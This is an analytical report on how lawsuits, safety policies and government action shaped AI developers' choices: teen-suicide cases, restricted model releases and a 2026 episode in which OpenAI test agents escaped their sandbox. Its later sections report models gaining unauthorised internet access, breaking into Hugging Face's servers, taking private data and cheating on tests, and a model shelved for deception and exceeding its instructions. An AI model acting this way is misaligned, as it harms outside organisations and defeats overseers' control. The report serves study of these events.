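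Whatever led developers to include fewer medical disclaimers, fear of lawsuits was apparently too weak to prevent it, even though a disclaimer took only a sentence. Developers did not ignore the law altogether. OpenAI blocked the name of one mayor who had threatened to sue, while its models were giving fewer and fewer warnings to a much larger number of patients. The mayor was an identifiable person with a familiar kind of defamation claim. A patient harmed by bad advice might never connect the injury with the chatbot, and would have to prove that the answer had caused it. Developers had also seen few lawsuits of this kind, apart from cases involving self-harm.

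### Whether warnings change behaviour

Sharma and colleagues counted what models wrote and did not study what patients did with it. In *Walters*, the reader, Riehl, checked the output, but he was a journalist with inside knowledge of the foundation. In the Delaware case, Starbuck says one person asked him whether an accusation was true, while another told him they believed he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) says users of AI Overviews almost never click on the sources, which suggests few check.

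A permanent warning appears on correct and incorrect answers alike, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. The Decoder cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi that found Google's overviews to be 91% accurate. At that rate, a user who took the warning seriously would have to check 100 answers to find nine errors, and would probably soon give up. If a system instead put warnings on only 20 of those answers, and these included seven of the nine errors, checking would be much more worthwhile. ChatGPT gave Riehl this more specific kind of warning when it could not open his link, and the court gave it weight.

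Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer, worded to reflect how serious the question is and how likely the user is to misunderstand. Tailoring the wording is probably the more valuable part of this proposal, but a developer's lawyers might be wary of it. If a system warns about some dangerous answers and misses one, the injured user can argue that the developer knew how to recognise the danger.

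## Chatbots and teenage users: Character.AI and OpenAI

People have rarely sued over a chatbot's medical advice, but since October 2024 several families have sued over teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot. State governments have since sued too. Character.AI and OpenAI, the main defendants, have both restricted what teenagers can do with their products, mostly after a family had sued the same company. The dates of the lawsuits and restrictions help show whether a developer takes a lawsuit against a rival as a sign that it will be sued too.

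### From one lawsuit to the next

Character.AI, developed by Character Technologies, is an app for talking to AI characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The complaint alleged that the program "misrepresents itself as a real person" and as a lover, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead, including the product liability claims. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reported.

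Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would lead lawyers to bring more cases. Three months later, on 26 August, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve such cases against the company in February 2026. The cases were still under way in December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* profiled one of the families.

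OpenAI therefore had ten months after Garcia's lawsuit to prepare for a similar claim. The Raines allege that it loosened its rules during that time. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a February 2025 revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The revision kept copyrighted material on the list of disallowed content but removed suicide and self-harm, instead telling the model to "take extra care in risky situations." It still said that ChatGPT must not encourage or enable self-harm.

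Authors had been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2023, but no family had yet sued it over a suicide. The difference in how OpenAI treated the two subjects is therefore consistent with a company that responds mainly to claims it already faces. But there is also a good reason to treat them differently, because a user loses little if ChatGPT refuses to recite a novel, while someone in distress may have nobody else to talk to.

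### What the Raines allege about GPT-4o

Adam Raine used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. His parents allege that OpenAI had planned to release it later that year, but that Altman brought the launch forward to the day before Google was due to present a new Gemini model. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. The complaint relies partly on press reports. It also says that OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, later described the process as "squeezed".

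OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Both accounts could be partly true, because a model can pass a test that misses the relevant failure. The complaint cites figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% when they continued the conversation over several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single questions.

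On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that broke its rules. Testing the chatbot with one question at a time would not detect this, and would provide little evidence of how it responds to a teenager who talks to it for hours every day.

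If the allegations about the schedule are true, competition with Google mattered more to OpenAI than any fear of lawsuits, just as competition with OpenAI had mattered more to Google when it launched Bard. Garcia did not sue until five months later, so OpenAI had no recent example of such a claim.

### Why these cases reach court

Lawyers can build this kind of claim more easily than most claims against AI developers. The victim is identifiable and has parents who can sue. A saved transcript records what the chatbot wrote, and the Raines' lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The victim confided in one company's product, so there is little doubt about whom to sue. A jury is also likely to sympathise with parents who have lost a child. By contrast, if a model slightly raises the chance of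 an epidemic, no victim can sue until the epidemic happens.

Proving that the chatbot caused the death is still difficult, and saved transcripts can help either side. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal.

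### Product, speech or platform

Chatbot developers could end such a case early by arguing that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, or that they are platforms under Section 230, a federal law that largely shields websites from liability for what their users post.

Character.AI argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, even when the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide, and that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words (AEI summarises the motion). Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

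OpenAI cited Section 230 as a defense in the Raines' lawsuit. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that the law is unlikely to protect chatbot makers, because it covers what users post and not what the platform creates.

If a court treats a chatbot as a product, a family can sue under strict liability for a defective design or a missing warning, without proving carelessness. The case is also much more likely to survive a request for dismissal, after which the developer has to hand over internal documents. Suppose a family claims $20 million and has a 30% chance of winning if the judge lets the case proceed. The developer would spend $200,000 asking for dismissal and, if that fails, another $5 million defending the case.

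| | Court treats output as speech | Court treats chatbot as a product |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that the case proceeds | 10% | 80% |
| Expected damages | $0.6 million | $4.8 million |
| Expected defence costs | $0.7 million | $4.2 million |
| Expected liability | $1.3 million | $9 million |

The harm is the same in both columns. Nearly half of the increase comes from defence costs.

FIRE, a free-speech group, objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway only briefly and superficially analyzed the First Amendment, which had barred similar claims against other media for decades. Design is also hard to separate from expression, since a reply that encourages a suicidal user consists of words but results from how engineers trained the model. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling. Other developers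 still have to allow for the chance that another judge will follow it.

### What the companies changed, and when

The main measures came in this order:

| Date | Measure | Earlier lawsuits against the same company |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines', a month earlier |
| November 2025 | Character.AI bans open-ended chat for under-18s | Garcia's, 13 months earlier, and several others |
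| January 2026 | OpenAI begins predicting which ChatGPT users are under 18 | The Raines' and several others |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Dozens by private plaintiffs, and Florida's in June |
| By September 2026 | OpenAI has repeatedly postponed its "adult mode" | The same |

OpenAI's parental controls let parents block access at set times and receive safety notifications. Its age prediction system estimates whether an account belongs to a minor and, if so, applies stricter settings. In their lawsuit, the Raines had asked for mandatory age verification, parental controls, and the automatic ending of conversations about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI introduced versions of two of these measures, one within about five weeks. The Raines call the changes "cosmetic" because OpenAI did not restore its old rule of refusing to discuss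 self-harm.

The timing is good evidence that the lawsuit affected OpenAI, but it does not show that legal cost was the only reason for the controls. The death had received a great deal of publicity, and Garcia (2025) testified before a Senate committee that September. OpenAI may also have started work on the controls before the Raines sued.

Character.AI's ban changed its product more than OpenAI's measures changed OpenAI's, because open-ended conversation was the app's main feature. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban. The first lawsuit alone was evidently not enough to prompt it, since the company had kept the feature available to teenagers for a year after Garcia sued and for five months after failing to get her case dismissed.

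The evidence on rivals is mixed. On the day the Raines sued, researchers at the think tank RAND published a study finding that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all needed refinement in how they answered questions about suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic said it would review the study and that Google did not respond to requests for comment. Meta, which was not a defendant in either case, said days later that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers. A news investigation published two weeks earlier had also put Meta under pressure over its lax chatbot rules.

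Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI seems to have influenced the Raines more clearly than it influenced OpenAI. The Raines sued OpenAI soon after Garcia's success in court, but OpenAI took its most visible precautions only after they sued. This evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI could have prepared privately without leaving much public record.

OpenAI's delay of its adult mode is more plausibly a precaution against future claims. Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would allow erotic content for verified adults that December. After successive delays, the feature still had no launch date by September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The plan depended on keeping minors out. If OpenAI mistook a child for an adult, the child could have seen sexual material and the parents could have had a claim. OpenAI held the feature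 back before anyone could sue over it, though it was already defending many other cases about minors. It is unknown whether expected lawsuits caused the delay, because unreliable age prediction would have been a reason to wait even without them.

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they shared lawyers and large parts of their complaints. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

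The states' lawsuits against OpenAI are mainly consumer protection cases. They may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This approach avoids some of the difficulty of proving what caused a particular death. The states took it from litigation against Meta. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for claiming that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge added $567 million in August 2026. That month Meta also agreed to settle with nearly every state, which could cost it up to $18 billion. After those results, a developer could expect a state's claim to cost far more than most claims by families.

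OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, after Florida's suit but before these eight. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaint may predate the new version. A safer product limits future claims, but the company remains liable for what has already happened. In response to the suits, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lacked, and called for industry-wide policies. Meta had also urged its competitors to adopt similar measures after agreeing to stronger protections. A company that has to pay for safeguards has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for them too.

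The states also ask the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". But the states' case rests largely on harm to consumers, and the familiar injuries they can document are more likely than catastrophic risk to determine what OpenAI pays.

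### Whether the protections work

There is little public evidence that teenagers have become safer. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports "encouraging engagement from families" with the parental controls, but gives no figures for how many families use them or what happened to their children. Character.AI's ban reduced open-ended chat on its app among users it identified as minors. Some of them may have moved to another chatbot, which would lower Character.AI's legal exposure without making them safer.

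Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 and rated it an unacceptable risk, with failures in five key areas (Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The group urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe version. The tests suggest that some of the product's protections did not work as intended, but they did not measure how many teenagers it harmed.

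Even so, the teen version's design has moved towards what the families asked for. Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that OpenAI tightened its restrictions on self-harm and eating disorders, and stopped the chatbot from suggesting that it has feelings for the user. Both Garcia and the Raines had complained of chatbots that imitated a human relationship. Elgan argues that by releasing the new version, OpenAI admitted that it knew the standard one was harmful and could have made it safer for adults too. The families' lawyers could make the same argument, a risk that Galasso and Luo warned about for redesigned products.

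### Privacy and access to help

Critics argue that age checks and refusals protect the company in ways that harm users. Age prediction requires analysing every user's behaviour, including that of adults, and an adult misclassified as a minor may have to submit a selfie or an identity document. A refusal keeps a dangerous answer out of the transcript, but it may drive away a teenager who has told nobody else about their distress. In its May 2024 rules, OpenAI itself told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised mental health, and to offer support and crisis resources.

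Expected liability can make the privacy problem worse. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are teenagers. Its age-prediction system catches 90% of the teenagers and misclassifies 5% of the adults, so it misses 10,000 teenagers and wrongly restricts 45,000 adults. A stricter setting catches 95% of the teenagers but misclassifies 10% of the adults, so it protects another 5,000 teenagers and wrongly restricts another 45,000 adults. A missed teenager could lead to a wrongful death claim, while a restricted adult will probably just complain, so the company's lawyers would favour the stricter setting.

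That setting may still be the right one, because mistaking a teenager for an adult could contribute to a death, while the opposite mistake is a nuisance. Without any age check, OpenAI would have to restrict everyone or give children the adult version. The states accuse it both of collecting children's data without proper consent and of failing to check whether users were children, so it can't escape liability just by collecting less information.

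A chatbot that declines to discuss methods of self-harm can still keep talking to the user or bring in another person. OpenAI alerts parents to certain high-risk situations without letting them read the conversations. In February 2026, it said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, who would be notified if the user might need support. These measures probably help more than refusal alone, though a teenager who is afraid of their parents may stop confiding in a chatbot that can alert them.

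## Releases restricted over biological and cyber misuse

OpenAI and Character.AI introduced most of their protections for teenagers after families sued them. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted several models because people might use them to make weapons or attack computer systems, or because the models might go beyond their instructions. No comparable series of lawsuits preceded these restrictions. The companies justified them by citing the models' capabilities and did not mention liability. The law may still have influenced these decisions indirectly, because a court can treat a developer's departure from safety practices as evidence of negligence.

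### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. They work in roughly this way:

1. The company defines a dangerous ability. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
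2. Staff and outside experts test the model, often in a version without its usual safeguards. They use difficult questions, red teaming, and trials that measure how much the model helps people with a relevant task.
3. The company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or has come too close to rule it out.
4. If so, it adds the required safeguards before release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

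A capability threshold can require safeguards that expected damages would not justify. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. If a court would hold the developer liable in 5% of such cases, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion, its expected damages are only $500,000. A company that considered only lawsuits would not spend $20 million on a safeguard, but one following a threshold policy would have to, because the requirement depends on what the model can do and not on whether a victim could sue.

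Conversely, a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide can expose its developer to a large claim without crossing any threshold for weapons or cyberattacks.

However, companies set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models cross them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview discusses a threshold for models that can "significantly help" expert teams develop new chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not crossed it, but conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos and many other models already had, because they made such teams more productive in general. Anthropic said this general help was not the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the policy. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff would probably argue for the literal reading.

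### What the companies restricted

| Model | Trigger | Restriction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Better results on weapons-related tests | General release with a filter and stronger security | To have protections ready before they were needed |
| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | Gradual gains in biology | General release with biological safeguards | Precaution |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws | Selected partners only, for cybersecurity | To help defenders before attackers had similar tools |
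| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Advanced cyber and biological abilities | Fable for everyone, with safeguards; Mythos by application | To prevent cyberattacks and dangerous weapons |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Deception and exceeding instructions in tests | Cancelled before its planned October launch | It fell short of OpenAI's safety standard |

Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Anthropic therefore could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring the protections. It also wanted to start improving its safeguards early, and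 said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor what users ask and what Claude answers. They initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless requests. It designed them to stop extended, multi-step help with making a weapon, not to hide single facts anyone could look up. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research.

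Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. The weights are so large that copying them at that speed would give staff time to notice the theft.

OpenAI reasoned similarly two months later about ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But earlier models had come close to the High threshold, and OpenAI thought that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it.

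The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Other experts thought that novices would still need laboratory skills, and that the agent's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced users by months. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway, and did the same for GPT-5.

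Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent both went on general release. Their safeguards used some computing power and probably blocked some legitimate requests, but neither company had to give up a launch. These cases therefore show only that developers will take precautions against catastrophic risk when the burden is modest.

### Mythos, for selected partners

In tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview independently found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. These skills could help a bank repair its software or a criminal break into it. Anthropic decided against general release and instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work.

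Anthropic still sold access to the restricted model, charging $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, and committed $100 million in usage credits. According to Anthropic, more than 40 organisations besides the launch partners received access. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, so limited access gave defenders a chance to repair some of them before criminals had similar tools.

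According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction. The policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic assessed cyberattacks under a separate framework for legal compliance, but did not give that framework as the reason for the restriction. Anthropic therefore chose to go beyond its main safety policy when it imposed one of the most costly restrictions of this period.

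Expected liability is a somewhat more plausible influence here than in the biological cases. A company that lost money in a cyberattack would know its losses, might trace the attack to a particular model, and could afford good lawyers. But Anthropic did not mention lawsuits when explaining the decision, and concern for the public or for its own reputation could have led to the same restriction.

By November 2026, Anthropic was selling the same underlying model in two versions, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed Fable to offer these capabilities more broadly despite the risk of misuse. The split reduced the conflict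 between caution and revenue, because Anthropic could sell the model widely without giving everyone its most dangerous abilities.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

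Further testing confirmed the concern. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. OpenAI made Astra the first model in the Critical category. It released the model in September, first to selected organisations and then to paying customers, but kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers.

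The delay was partly a response to an earlier security breach. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had paused everything, and then taken extra time on safety, after some of its other models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring added under the new precautions required about 20% more computing. The precautions also changed the model. In tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might have stopped some of the requests Astra did not refuse. OpenAI warned that the protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

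On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

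OpenAI's reason was therefore the model's own behaviour, not misuse by criminals. An agent that exceeds its instructions might delete a customer's files or enter an account without permission, and the owner could bring a fairly ordinary lawsuit. OpenAI did not cite the risk of such lawsuits as a reason, but its decision would have reduced that risk as well as the risk of more serious harm.

The cancellation of its planned launch kept OpenAI out of the market only briefly. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). The same month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

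### Other pressures on the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI cited their own safety policies or standards as reasons for most of these restrictions. The Mythos system card presents employees' views mainly as evidence of what the model could do. Anthropic surveyed staff and collected their reports, but did not say that staff had demanded a restricted release.

Reputation probably mattered more than OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged. Both were preparing to go public in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some work and Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough to continue (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). They faced much the same American tort law, so expected liability alone does not explain why they acted differently. OpenAI's recent security failure is a better explanation.

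The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 after the Hugging Face incident, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. None of the companies mentioned the bill when explaining their restrictions.

### The case that liability acts in the background

Expected liability could influence a developer's safety policy even if no announcement mentions it. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a developer that releases a model without testing it for misuse, and a criminal who uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They consider it plausible that the developer would be liable if reasonable safeguards would have prevented the attack.

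After Anthropic and OpenAI had both added biological safeguards as a precaution, it became harder for a third company with a similar model to argue that it could not have been expected to add them too. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended that the industry follow OpenAI's approach to ChatGPT Agent. A plaintiff's expert witness could cite recommendations like this one.

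*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force. It also points out that following an industry's customs isn't always enough to show reasonable care. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, although most tugboats had none. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could be negligent for omitting an inexpensive safeguard even if all its competitors had omitted it too.

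A company's own promises can also count against it. American courts often let juries consider a defendant's internal safety rules as evidence of what care was reasonable. Breaking such a rule does not automatically make the company negligent, since the rule may be stricter than the law. But a developer that promised to test for biological risks, skipped the tests and was then sued over an attack would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

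Expected liability probably does influence these decisions in the background, but it is more likely to discourage a company from falling behind on precautions than to make it adopt them first. No industry custom required Anthropic to protect Opus 4 as it did, or to withhold Mythos from the public. By going first, Anthropic helped create a standard that a court could later apply to Anthropic itself. It also put in writing that it could not rule out a dangerous capability, which a lawyer concerned only with reducing legal exposure might have advised against.

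### When a company weakens its promises

The main objection is that developers can loosen their policies without legal penalty. In 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a change critics later cited in a public statement calling the company unsafe (The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). Anthropic says the revised policy reflects its current understanding of AI. The revision also added requirements, including regular public reports on its models' risks.

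No court is known to have penalised Anthropic for the change, and Anthropic had little reason to expect a penalty under negligence law. A person can sue for negligence only after suffering an injury, and a voluntary policy is usually not a contract with the public. If a catastrophe happened later, the victims could show that Anthropic had once promised more. That might help them win damages, but the promise would no longer have been in force to help prevent the catastrophe.

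Treating promises as evidence can even encourage companies to promise less. If a developer's policy promises a pause and the developer breaks that promise, a future plaintiff can use the policy against it. Removing the promise in advance avoids this risk with little downside, so a developer that doubts it could pause while its competitors continued has a legal incentive to do so. There is no evidence that this incentive motivated Anthropic.

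Some commitments now have direct legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a framework for complying with such laws, separate from the company's more ambitious policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that its Preparedness Framework can go beyond current legal requirements, and Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary. The separation lets a company set higher goals for itself, but probably also makes them easier to abandon without breaking the law.

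The California law can also put pressure on release decisions. Two weeks before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said the company may have broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation may have made OpenAI more careful, but it concerned missing documents for models already released, which cancelling Astra would not have supplied.

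### The export-control order of June 2026

The federal government showed in 2026 that it could act much faster than a court hearing an injury claim. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now in effect licenses advanced models, although the president's executive order on testing them described a voluntary system.

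The order cannot have caused the restrictions on Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Mythos Preview, because those restrictions came before it. The companies may have feared government action before June, but their published explanations give little evidence that they did.

For later releases, the threat of government action is a serious alternative explanation to expected lawsuits. The Commerce Department took two models off the market for 19 days without waiting for an injury or a trial. If those models had earned $30 million a day, Anthropic would have lost $570 million in sales. For a company that saw a 5% chance of a similar order, the expected loss would be $28.5 million, which would justify a good deal of extra testing but a delay of less than one day.

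The evidence that the order made developers more cautious is mixed. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of government influence, because the government asked for it. Anthropic lost access to its own best models in June, but by August it was insisting that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI did slow down that month, but it had just suffered a security failure. It said it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived people and exceeded its instructions, which has no obvious connection with export controls. The order probably gave both companies a reason to consult officials before releasing their most capable models, though this is a different kind of caution from building safer models.

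## OpenAI models that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

In July 2026, the month before OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, some of its other models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Until then, harm from a model acting outside its developer's limits had been mostly hypothetical, and nobody can sue over hypothetical harm. The intrusion had an identifiable victim that could calculate its losses. It also happened before any release decision, and a launch review would not have stopped it because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

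### What the models did

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it and began searching other organisations' systems for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They were mostly trying to cheat on tasks they could not solve. Of the tasks they discussed with one another during the intrusion, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898 in the test) that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

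The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained internal credentials and some private data. Some agents copied private test material into a public dataset. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets and one database among what they reached, in about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents also entered four accounts on other services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed, and took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's customers were unaffected. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped, so its losses were probably mostly the cost of investigation and repair.

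Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July, announced this the next day, and published a full report on 26 August.

Other incidents then came to light, most of them much less serious. Nolan (2026) reported that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) said that agents had also used more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication, which did not amount to hacking.

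By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, including four Australian government bodies (Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*). After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had begun a review of about 50 petabytes of data, which led to the notices. They cover multiple incidents, not all of them break-ins. In some cases, OpenAI said, models had used internet access in unintended ways or with too few restrictions. It considered the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe case (IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026)).

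In a separate incident on 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI judged this less serious than the earlier incidents, and there are no reports of damage to outsiders.

### The claims a victim could bring

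The most general claim is negligence, and OpenAI's report would help a claimant prove it. In late May, six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI was already monitoring its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It concluded that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. A claimant could argue that OpenAI had been warned and had an affordable precaution available.

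OpenAI could argue that nobody had foreseen an attack of this kind, but this may not persuade a jury. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. A better defence may be that American courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

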